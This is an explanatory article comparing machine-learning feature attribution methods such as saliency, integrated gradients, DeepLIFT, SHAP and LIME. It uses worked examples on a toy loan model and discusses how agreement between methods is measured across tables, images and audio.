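# Do attribution methods agree with each other on tables, images and audio?

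## What do attribution methods compute?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's predictions one at a time. An attribution is a list of scores, one for how much each input feature mattered to the prediction. The features may be the columns of a table, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the time steps of a recording, and data scientists apply much the same methods to all of them. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Captum, a free software library that offers most of the methods below, so switching methods takes little more than changing a name in the code. Switching often changes the scores a good deal. Some of that difference comes from the model, but much of it arises because the methods define how much a feature mattered in different ways.

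### A loan model with three columns

A model is a function that turns an input into a number. Training adjusts the function's constants, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. The weights then stay fixed, and a prediction is the output for one new input.

Take a lender's table with three columns: yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. Each column is a feature. Suppose training on past loans has produced this function, where a higher score means a safer applicant:

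$$f = 6\,\min(\text{income},\,5)\;-\;2\,\max(0,\;2\cdot\text{debt}-\text{years})$$

Income adds 6 points per 10,000 dollars up to 50,000 dollars, and income above that adds nothing. Debt subtracts points, and time in the job offsets part of the loss. One applicant earns 80,000 dollars, owes 40,000 and has two years in the job, so the input is (8, 4, 2) and the prediction is 30 − 12 = 18. This function is a very small neural network. Its bends come from max(0, *z*), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, and large networks use millions of these units. Nobody can understand a large network just by reading its formula, as we can here, but the arithmetic of attribution is the same.

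The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is how fast the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. For this applicant the gradient is (0, −4, 2). The slope for income is zero because 80,000 dollars is well above the ceiling, so a small raise doesn't change the output.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". The loan model needs three numbers, so a method can't remove income without putting another value in its place. A common default baseline is all zeros, and the loan model gives the applicant (0, 0, 0) a score of 0.

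### Methods that use slopes near the input

Saliency is the size of each slope, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed it for image classifiers. They reasoned from linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. The loan applicant's saliency is (0, 4, 2), so income scores 0 even though it earned the applicant 30 points.

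SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted cleaner heatmaps, which are pictures of attribution scores. They conjectured that raw gradients look noisy because slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. As evidence, they moved gradually from a photograph to a copy that people couldn't tell apart from it. A single pixel's slopes changed markedly along the way, while the predicted class stayed correct. They recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and, judging by eye, saw little gain from averaging over more than 50 noisy copies. In the loan model, noise on income with a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars puts about one copy in six below the ceiling, where the slope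 is 6, so income's score rises from 0 to about 1. Some versions of the method average the signed slopes, while others take absolute values first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and that this is no longer true if absolute values are taken before averaging.

Gradient × input multiplies each signed slope by the feature's own value, $x_i\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$, and gives the applicant (0, −16, 4). In a linear model, this product is weight times value, which is what the feature adds to the total. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) pointed out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method implicitly uses an all-zero input as its baseline. It assumes that the slope at the applicant holds all the way back to zero, which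 is badly wrong for income.

### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Write $x'$ for the baseline. Feature ablation replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the change:

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ set to }x'_i)$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described an early version for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered parts of a picture and watched the classifier's output. With a zero baseline, the loan applicant's attributions are (30, −12, 4).

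Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (8, 4, 2), the slope for income is 6 for the first 62.5 per cent and 0 afterwards. The average slope is 3.75, so income's attribution is 3.75 × 8 = 30. The full attribution is (30, −16, 4), which adds up to 18, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and it means that the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

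Computers replace the integral with a sum over *m* points:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

With four points, income gets 24 and the total is 12, a third less than it should be. With 100 points, the total is 17.76. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a translation model. They advised checking the total every time. The check takes little compute and catches purely numerical errors that could otherwise be mistaken for disagreements between methods.

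DeepLIFT produces a similar result with one backward pass. It first runs the baseline and the real input through the network, storing every unit's output for each. It then works back from the prediction, dividing the difference in output among the units and finally among the features. Its Rescale rule replaces the local slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the loan network, income enters through a unit that computes max(0, 5 − income). Between baseline and applicant, that unit's input falls from 5 to −3 and its output from 5 to 0, so the ratio is 5/8, whereas the slope at the applicant's income is 0. Combined with the network's weights, this ratio gives income 30 points.

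Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar flat region in a network with two inputs, whose output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero. Ablation also gives zero, because the output stays at its maximum when only one input is set to 0. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline splits the credit equally between the two inputs.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order. In the loan model, debt lowers the output by 16 points if it is added before years and by 12 if it is added after. The Shapley value is the average change over all orders, which here is −14 for debt and 2 for years. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the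 model's average prediction as the starting point, so a feature in a linear model with independent columns gets its weight times its distance from its average, $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so general-purpose software usually estimates Shapley values by sampling.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a linear model around one prediction. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off, runs them through the original model, and fits the linear model to the results, giving closer copies more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The user has to choose how fast the weight falls with distance and how many features to keep. Lundberg and Lee showed that one weighting makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, and they named that version Kernel SHAP.

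For the loan applicant the methods come out as follows, with a zero baseline wherever one is needed.

| Method | Income | Debt | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | −16 | 4 | −12 |
| Feature ablation | 30 | −12 | 4 | 22 |
| Integrated gradients | 30 | −16 | 4 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 30 | −16 | 4 | 18 |
| Shapley values | 30 | −14 | 2 | 18 |

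Three of the six rows satisfy completeness, but they split the points between debt and years in two different ways. This is possible because completeness fixes only the total, not each feature's share.

The baseline can matter more than the method. Suppose the lender uses an average applicant, (6, 2, 3), who scores 28, as the baseline. Integrated gradients now returns (0, −8, −2). Income's attribution drops from the largest to zero because the average applicant is also past the ceiling, and the attribution for years turns negative because two years is less than three. The model and the prediction have not changed, but the lender is now asking why the score is lower than the average applicant's instead of what built it up from nothing.

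### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, sort attribution methods by what they measure. One group measures sensitivity, how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. The other measures contribution, how much of the output is owed to the feature's value compared with a baseline. (They call these local and global attribution, terms that other writers use for something else.)

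Their example is a linear model of capital after ten years, 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Somebody deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the slopes, and the second investment's slope is almost ten times the first's. If the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. Ranking the investments by these contributions reverses the ranking by slope, and both rankings are correct.

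Saliency and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Ablation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP measure contribution, and so does LIME when its features are on/off switches. Gradient × input aims to measure contribution but uses only a single slope. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, further divide the contribution methods by whether the reference they measure from is fixed in advance, chosen by the user or drawn from the whole data distribution. They trained a small network on 2,000 rows generated from a known formula. One column had a mean of 2 and a weight of 1 in the formula. The plain gradient gave that column a score of about 1 regardless of its value in each row. The column's contribution should average 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from the column mean. Ranking features by these three sets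 of scores will give three different rankings, even though the network has learned the formula well.

### What changes with the modality

A modality is a kind of input data, such as tables, images, audio or text. The same formulas apply to each modality, but four of the things they rely on differ between modalities.

The most obvious difference between tables and images is the number of features. The loan table has three, while an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, even without counting colour channels separately. Ablation has to run the model again for every feature, and Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that take hours on a single image. A gradient covers all the features in one backward pass. Computing time alone therefore pushes people towards different methods for different data.

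Types of data also differ in how much neighbouring features repeat one another. A pixel usually resembles the pixels around it, so covering one removes almost no information. This is the same problem as in the two-input network, but with many more inputs. Ancona and colleagues covered a photograph with grey patches of several sizes, and the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. Columns in a table can be strongly correlated too, but their order carries no information, so they have no meaningful neighbours.

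What zero means depends on the data. In pictures of handwritten digits, zero is the black background, so Shrikumar and colleagues used it as the baseline. For DNA, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. In ordinary photographs, black is a colour like any other. Smilkov and colleagues warn that if a classifier correctly spots a black ball on a white background, multiplying by the input guarantees that the ball is never highlighted, because black pixels have the value zero. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the word's embedding (the list of numbers that encodes it) to zero. No real word has an all-zero embedding, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, closely tie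 the choice of baseline in image models to the idea of a missing feature.

In tables, the meaning of zero depends on preprocessing. Analysts often subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training. Zero then means "average", so a default baseline of zeros compares every row with an average row, even if nobody intended that. If analysts number a column's categories 0, 1, 2 and so on, gradient × input always gives a score of zero to whichever category happens to be numbered 0.

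The last choice is what counts as one feature. A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three slopes. Ribeiro and colleagues scored super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greyed them out to represent their absence. Language models read tokens, which may be fragments of words. Miglani and colleagues point out that replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" can produce a Florida city that does not exist, so Captum lets users score whole phrases. To compare attributions over different units, someone must first add up the finer scores within each coarser unit.

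### Agreement, known answers and the model

Two methods agree to the extent that their scores match, but a match is little evidence that the scores are any good. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give exactly the same scores for the loan applicant. The gradient and ablation also match exactly in the two-input network, where both give each input a score of zero even though the inputs together produce the whole output.

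Recovering a known answer is a different test, and the answer has to come from an outside source, such as the formula that generated a table or a sound that an experimenter planted in a recording. This test also differs from describing the model, because a trained model may not have learned the formula. Suppose years in the job had no bearing on repayment in the lender's records, but the model picked up the column by accident. A score of 4 for years would then describe the model correctly despite being wrong about repayment. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that separates errors in the method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the input, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. When a method misses a known answer, the fault may lie with the method or with what the model learned, and a second method that misses it in the same way does not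 settle which.

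## How is agreement between two attributions measured?

Two attributions of one prediction rarely match exactly, so comparing them requires deciding which differences count. The researchers who coined the term "disagreement problem" introduced a commonly used set of six measures. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods in their work, and 84 per cent said they regularly saw the methods disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked the top features in a different order, or gave a feature opposite signs. Some also cared about the relative order of two particular features, such as salary and credit score.

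The interviewees did not count a difference in raw values as disagreement, because each method has its own scale. For example, the loan applicant's debt has a saliency of 4, which is a slope, and an integrated gradients score of −16, which is in points, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

### Six measures on one pair of attributions

Suppose the lender's model now has five columns, and two methods score the same prediction:

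| | Income | Debt | Savings | Years | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | −8 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Method B | −9 | −5 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

Income's score could change sign like this if method A measures from zero and method B measures from an average applicant who earns more. All six measures start by ordering the features by the absolute size of their scores. The order is income, debt, savings, years, age for method A and income, years, debt, savings, age for method B.

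Four of the measures look only at the *k* highest-ranked features. Write $T_A$ and $T_B$ for these two sets, and take *k* = 3.

**Feature agreement** is the fraction of the top *k* features that the two sets share, $|T_A\cap T_B|/k$. Here both sets contain income and debt, so the score is 2/3.

**Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Income is first in both, but debt is second in one and third in the other, so the score is 1/3.

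**Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if its sign matches. Debt qualifies and income does not, which gives 1/3 again.

**Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign. Neither feature has both, so the score is 0.

The other two measures apply to any set of features that the user cares about, which here is all five.

**Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient, $1-6\sum d_i^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. The differences are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the result is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This measure ranges from −1 to 1, while the other five measures range from 0 to 1.

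**Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs. The methods agree on eight of them and differ on two (years and debt, years and savings), so the score is 0.8.

One pair of attributions has therefore scored anything from 0 to 0.8. Which number matters depends on the use. A bank that has to give an applicant reasons for a refusal needs the signs to be right, while an analyst looking for columns to drop may not care about them. Rank correlation is unsuitable for the bank because it compares only the order of the absolute sizes and ignores signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two attributions with identical absolute sizes whose rank correlation is 1.00, although the Pearson correlation of their signed scores is −0.83. It also shows a Pearson correlation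 of 1 alongside very different rankings, which can happen because adding the same amount to every score leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged but can reorder the absolute sizes.

Other studies use closely related measures. *MCIR* (2026) compares top-*k* sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. For the lender's pair, the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5, while feature agreement is 0.67. To compare whole rankings, *MCIR* uses Kendall's coefficient, which equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1 when there are no ties. For the lender's pair, it is 0.6.

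### What random attributions would score

Two random rankings of five features would have an average feature agreement of 0.6 on their top three, so a score of 0.67 is only slightly above chance. Each feature in the second ranking's top three has a 3/5 chance of also being in the first's. In general, the chance level for the top *k* of *n* features is *k/n*.

The paper that introduced the six measures sets *k* to 5 on a table with seven columns. Each top-five set leaves out only two columns, so any two sets share at least three, and feature agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Random rankings average 5/7, or 0.71, and reach 0.8 or more in 11 cases out of 21. With 5 of 100 features, random rankings average 0.05, and 77 per cent of random pairs share no top-five features. A score of 0.6 is therefore the lowest possible on the seven-column table, but random rankings of 100 features would produce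 it only about six times in 10,000.

The same reasoning gives chance averages for all six measures, if we treat each sign as a coin toss:

| Measure | Chance average | Top 3 of 5 | Top 5 of 7 | Top 5 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | *k/n* | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Rank agreement | 1/*n* | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Sign agreement | *k*/2*n* | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Signed rank agreement | 1/2*n* | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
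| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation between two random rankings averages zero for any number of features, but its spread depends on that number. With $n$ features, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven features and 0.10 for 100. Averaging over many predictions doesn't necessarily reduce this spread. If each method ranks the columns in much the same way for every row, a thousand rows provide little more information than one, and an average correlation of 0.4 on seven columns could still be due to chance.

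Statisticians who study feature selection met this problem earlier. They run a selection procedure several times on different samples of the data and ask whether it picks the same columns. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an overlap score with a correction for chance. If the two sets share *r* features, the index is

$$\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}$$

Kuncheva's index equals 0 when two sets overlap as much as they would on average by chance, and 1 when they are identical. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names it and the Jaccard index as the most widely accepted measures for comparing such sets. Two top-five sets that share four features have a feature agreement of 0.8 regardless of how many columns the table has, but Kuncheva's index is 0.3 if the table has seven columns and 0.79 if it has 100. For the lender's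 pair, the index is 0.17.

Some researchers use a stricter baseline than completely random rankings, which are easy to beat. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated SHAP attributions of the same cases with fresh background samples or retrained models. Their reference for rankings was a shared ordering scrambled at random to varying degrees, and their reference for raw scores was a fixed total divided among the features at random. On a credit table with ten columns, the distance between raw scores exceeded its reference in about 0 per cent of comparisons, while changes in the top three features exceeded their reference in 10 to 65 per cent, depending on the model and the sampling scheme. The two references come from different random models, so these percentages are not strictly comparable. But the rankings also look unstable on a simpler count. For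 one neural network on this table, the highest-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' scores are close enough that small changes reorder them. A raw distance does not show such swaps, and a top-*k* measure can exaggerate them. Checking the gap between the *k*th score and the next one helps in judging how much a low feature agreement means.

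### What changes with pixels, signs and pooling

All six measures make sense for tables, where each column has its own meaning, but a single pixel has almost no meaning by itself. If one method gives its highest scores to the pixels along the edge of a dog's ear and another to the pixels right beside them, their feature agreement is 0, although the two heatmaps look alike.

The study that introduced the six measures therefore tested agreement on photographs in two ways. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole super-pixels, so all six measures applied. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and for these the study used only rank correlation over the entire image. The two sets of results differ in the feature unit as well as in the methods, so comparing them does not show which family of methods agrees better. A weakness of rank correlation over an image is that it counts the order of unimportant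 pixels as much as the order of important ones, and most of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture may be background with scores near zero.

Choosing *k* as a percentage of the features makes modalities somewhat easier to compare, because the chance level of feature agreement is then the same for all of them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent for both tables and images. Small percentages work less well for narrow tables, since 5 per cent of seven columns is less than one column.

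Saliency also complicates sign agreement because it discards the gradient's signs. With *k* = 2, the original loan applicant's gradient (0, −4, 2) and saliency (0, 4, 2) have a feature agreement of 1 but a sign agreement of 0.5, even though their magnitudes are identical. Low sign agreement between saliency and any signed method may therefore reflect only the missing signs.

Smoothing a heatmap can also change how its pixels rank. Suppose one pixel in a row scores 9 between two zeros, and three adjacent pixels elsewhere in the row score 5 each. The 9 ranks first, but averaging each pixel with the two beside it lowers the 9 to 3 and leaves the middle 5 unchanged, so the middle 5 now ranks higher. Some methods have smoothing built in. Grad-CAM, for example, scores the coarse regions of a hidden layer in an image network, and software then stretches the result to the size of the picture. *AttributionLab*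 (2023) gives this stretching as the reason for the low precision of Grad-CAM and similar methods.

The way scores are pooled into larger units can also change their ranking. Suppose one audio channel has scores of +5 and −5 at two time steps, and another has +3 and +3. If we add the signed scores, the second channel ranks higher, with 6 against 0. If we add absolute values, the first ranks higher, with 10 against 6. Neither rule is wrong, but two studies that pool differently can rank the channels differently from the same attribution.

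*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that such post-processing and the choice of which model output to explain both strongly affect how methods perform in evaluations. A classifier's raw score for a class and its probability for that class change at different rates as the input changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise that, when two methods disagree, the first step should be to check that both explain the same output and score the same feature units.

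### Measures against a planted signal

When experimenters build the data themselves, they can compare an attribution with the features they made relevant. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, did this with tables, images and sound. Their tables are symbolic functional data: a formula computes the target from a few columns, and the remaining columns are noise. If *k* columns enter the formula, **functional precision** is

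$$\frac{|\{\text{top-}k\text{ features of the attribution}\}\cap\{k\text{ features in the formula}\}|}{k}$$

This measure is feature agreement with the answer key in place of the second attribution, and its chance level is again *k/n*. Because the two sets have the same size, precision (the share of selected features that are correct) equals recall (the share of correct features that the method selected).

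If two attributions have functional precisions *p* and *q*, their feature agreement must be at least *p* + *q* − 1, so two methods that each find 90 per cent of the relevant columns share at least 80 per cent of their top *k*. High agreement does not guarantee high precision, however, because two methods can share their entire top *k* and both have a functional precision of zero.

Functional precision counts a column as correct if it is in the formula, even if it did not affect the row being explained. If a column in the formula equals its baseline value in some row, its contribution there is zero, and a contribution method that correctly reports this may score lower.

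For images, Shi and colleagues placed a 32-by-32-pixel picture on a 224-by-224 background. They drew the smallest rectangle around the 1,024 highest-scored pixels and compared it with the picture's actual square. Their score is the **intersection over union (IoU)**, the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. An attribution that scatters its top pixels over the whole image gets a rectangle as large as the image and an IoU of about 0.02. Saliency scored 0.021 on two networks that had learned nothing.

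The rectangle makes this measure very sensitive to stray pixels. If 1,023 of an attribution's top pixels fell inside a centred square and one fell in a corner of the image, its functional precision would be 0.999. But the rectangle would stretch from that corner to the far side of the square, 128 by 128 pixels, so the IoU would be only 0.06.

**Attribution mass** avoids choosing a top *k*. It is the share of the total absolute score that falls on the relevant features. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, one of ten channels contains a spoken word, and they compute each channel's importance as

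$$\frac{\sum_t |a_{c,t}|}{\sum_{c'}\sum_t |a_{c',t}|}$$

where $a_{c,t}$ is the score of channel *c* at time *t*. Signs disappear, and so does any information about when the word occurred. They label the audio results functional precision as well. Whether one takes the share itself or asks how often the right channel ranks first, an uninformative attribution averages 0.1.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports the share of attribution mass that falls on noise columns. In its synthetic linear table, 5 of 20 columns matter, so evenly spread scores would put 75 per cent of the mass on noise. For this table it also defines a correct score for each column, based on the column's weight times the value's distance from the column mean. These scores measure contribution relative to the mean, so a saliency method that reported every weight perfectly would not match them.

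A reference level matters just as much when researchers add useless columns to real data. Schwarzschild and colleagues did so on a table about electricity and found that LIME ranked at least one useless column in its top five for 11.8 per cent of predictions. This is much better than chance, since random rankings would do so for more than 98 per cent.

With natural images, researchers often use an expert's outline in place of a planted signal. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They measured the share of each heatmap's highlighted area that fell inside a doctor's tracing of the ventricle. The usual chance level is the share of the image that the tracing covers. But real heatmaps are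 not spread evenly, so Han and Kim put random maps through the same scoring steps and got chance levels of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture.

On adult scans, two networks' heatmaps overlapped the traced ventricle 3.55 and 4.20 times as much as expected by chance, an 18 per cent difference. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. This changed the first network's prediction twice as much as replacing a control region of equal size, and the second network's six times as much. The overlap score could not show this gap because it compares a heatmap with a tracing and does not test whether the network uses the traced region. In 62 per cent of the first network's cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the area highlighted by the heatmap changed the prediction, but the overlap was still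 3.39 times chance.

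## When must two methods agree, and when must they differ?

Some agreements and disagreements between attribution methods follow from algebra alone, regardless of what the model has learned. We can show both with functions of one or two inputs, because we can calculate every score exactly.

### Four functions worked by hand

The baseline is zero throughout.

| Function and input | Saliency | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Feature ablation |
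|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| x² at any x | 2\|x\| | 2x² | x² | x² |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1 − e^(−5x) at 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

For 3x₁ + x₂, saliency returns the weights (3, 1) at every input. The other methods return weight times value, so the top feature changes from x₁ to x₂. As with the two investments, the order reverses only because saliency measures sensitivity and the other methods measure contribution. In a linear model, the two rankings are sure to match only if all the features have the same absolute value.

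Preprocessing can make two methods agree in magnitude. Ancona and colleagues scaled images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1. When pixels have only those two values, gradient × input has the same absolute value as saliency, whatever the network.

For x², gradient × input is twice the integrated gradients (IG) score. At x = 3 the slope is 6, but the average slope between 0 and 3 is only 3. For a power xᵖ, gradient × input is *p* times the score that completeness requires. This doesn't affect the ranking if every feature enters with the same power, but it can if the powers differ. For x₁³ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), gradient × input gives (3, 2), while IG and ablation give (1, 2).

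The product x₁x₂ adds an interaction. Each feature's slope is the other feature's value, so saliency ranks x₂ first. Ablation gives each feature 2, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero. Its scores therefore sum to 4, although the output is 2. IG divides the output equally between the features. Sarpong and Commey use a product like this to show how much the baseline matters. If we move the baseline to (2, 0), only x₂ differs from the input, and IG gives (0, 2).

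The last function, 1 − e^(−5x), rises steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 its output is 0.993 but its slope is only 0.034. This is called gradient saturation. The output is so close to its limit of 1 that a small change in x barely affects it. If we add a weak second feature to get 1 − e^(−5x₁) + 0.1x₂, saliency at (1, 1) ranks x₂ first and IG ranks x₁ first.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat saturation as a defect of gradients. They require that when an input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, a method gives that feature a non-zero score. This is a reasonable requirement for a measure of contribution, but a measure of sensitivity is correct to give a score of zero where the slope is zero.

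SmoothGrad hardly changes the result for 1 − e^(−5x). Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average slope from 0.034 to 0.038, and noise of 0.2 raises it to 0.056. IG avoids the problem only if it uses enough steps. With a single step it is the same as gradient × input, so using too few steps can make the two methods agree purely through numerical error.

### Why interactions force a choice

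Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-*n*. A method has it if the scores of every group of *n* features add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero together. Ablation has the property for *n* = 1 by construction. IG has it when *n* is the total number of features, a case called completeness.

For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 1), no list of scores can add up to the drop in output for every set of features removed. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 2, so each score would have to be 2. Removing both also lowers the output by 2, so the scores would have to add up to 2. By the same argument, ablation must differ from every complete method on any function of two features, wherever those features interact.

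The choice of method affects which pixels rank highest. Ancona and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and deleted pixels from an image one at a time, in the order each method ranked them. Ablation's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's order had the larger effect. They suggest that several white pixels in the middle of the digit affected the output together but not individually, so ablation gave each of them a low score.

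Complete methods can also differ from one another. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value along the entire line from zero, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### When the scores must match

The broadest guarantee of agreement is for linear models. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT, ablation and ε-LRP all return each feature's weight times its value on a linear model with a zero baseline. ε-LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back layer by layer and gives each unit a share in proportion to the weighted signal it sent forward. The constant ε prevents division by a number too near zero when the total signal is small.

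IG, ablation and Shapley values must also match on any additive function, meaning a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_i h_i(x_i)$. Each method gives feature *i* the score $h_i(x_i)-h_i(x'_i)$, no matter how curved $h_i$ is. Gradient × input generally gives a different score, as it does for x². Ancona and colleagues overlook additive functions in one proof, where they assume that every non-linear model has a pair of interacting features. The function x₁² + x₂² is non-linear but has no such pair, and IG and ablation both satisfy Sensitivity-*n* on it for every *n*.

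For deep networks, Ancona and colleagues rewrite three methods as versions of the same backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation follows every path from a feature to the output, multiplies the weights and slopes along it, and adds up the paths. Suppose a nonlinear unit receives a signal $z$ and outputs $u(z)$, and write $\bar z$ for the signal it receives when the network runs on the baseline. The methods use different factors at that unit:

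$$\underbrace{u'(z)}_{\text{gradient × input}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{u(z)}{z}}_{\varepsilon\text{-LRP}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{u(z)-u(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}}_{\text{DeepLIFT (Rescale)}}$$

The attribution is the result multiplied by the feature's value or, for DeepLIFT, by the feature's distance from the baseline. If ε is small enough to ignore, two exact equivalences follow.

ε-LRP and gradient × input are identical if every nonlinear unit is a ReLU, because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope. Both are 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative input.

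DeepLIFT with a zero baseline is identical to ε-LRP if the network has no biases (constants that units add to their incoming signals) and every nonlinear unit outputs zero when it receives zero. Under these conditions, an all-zero input produces zero at every unit, so $\bar z$ and $u(\bar z)$ drop out of DeepLIFT's factor. ReLU outputs zero at zero, as does tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

A ReLU network without biases meets both sets of conditions, so IG with a zero baseline agrees with the other three methods on it. Doubling the network's input doubles its output, so the slopes stay the same from zero to the input, and their average equals the slope at the input. The function min(x₁, x₂) is an example, because it equals x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), which has no bias terms. At the input (1, 3), gradient × input and IG both give the attributions (1, 0).

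Ordinary networks fail the condition on biases because they are nearly always trained with them. For example, the unit max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3. DeepLIFT, IG and ablation all give 2, but gradient × input and ε-LRP give 3 because they treat the slope as 1 all the way from zero. The loan model has units both with and without a constant. Debt and years enter through a unit without one, and gradient × input and IG gave the same scores, −16 for debt and 4 for years. Income enters through a unit with a ceiling of 5, where gradient × input gave 0 and IG gave 30.

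Sarpong and Commey list the absence of biases as a condition for ε-LRP to match gradient × input, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues doesn't need this condition. For example, both methods give 3 for max(0, x − 1) at x = 3, despite the bias. The match with DeepLIFT does require a network without biases.

The equivalences also fail for other kinds of unit. For a tanh unit with an input of 2, the slope is 0.07 but the output divided by the input is 0.48, so gradient × input and ε-LRP differ almost sevenfold. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 for an input of zero. At an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.25 but ε-LRP's factor is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features in networks with sigmoid units and failed to produce meaningful attributions.

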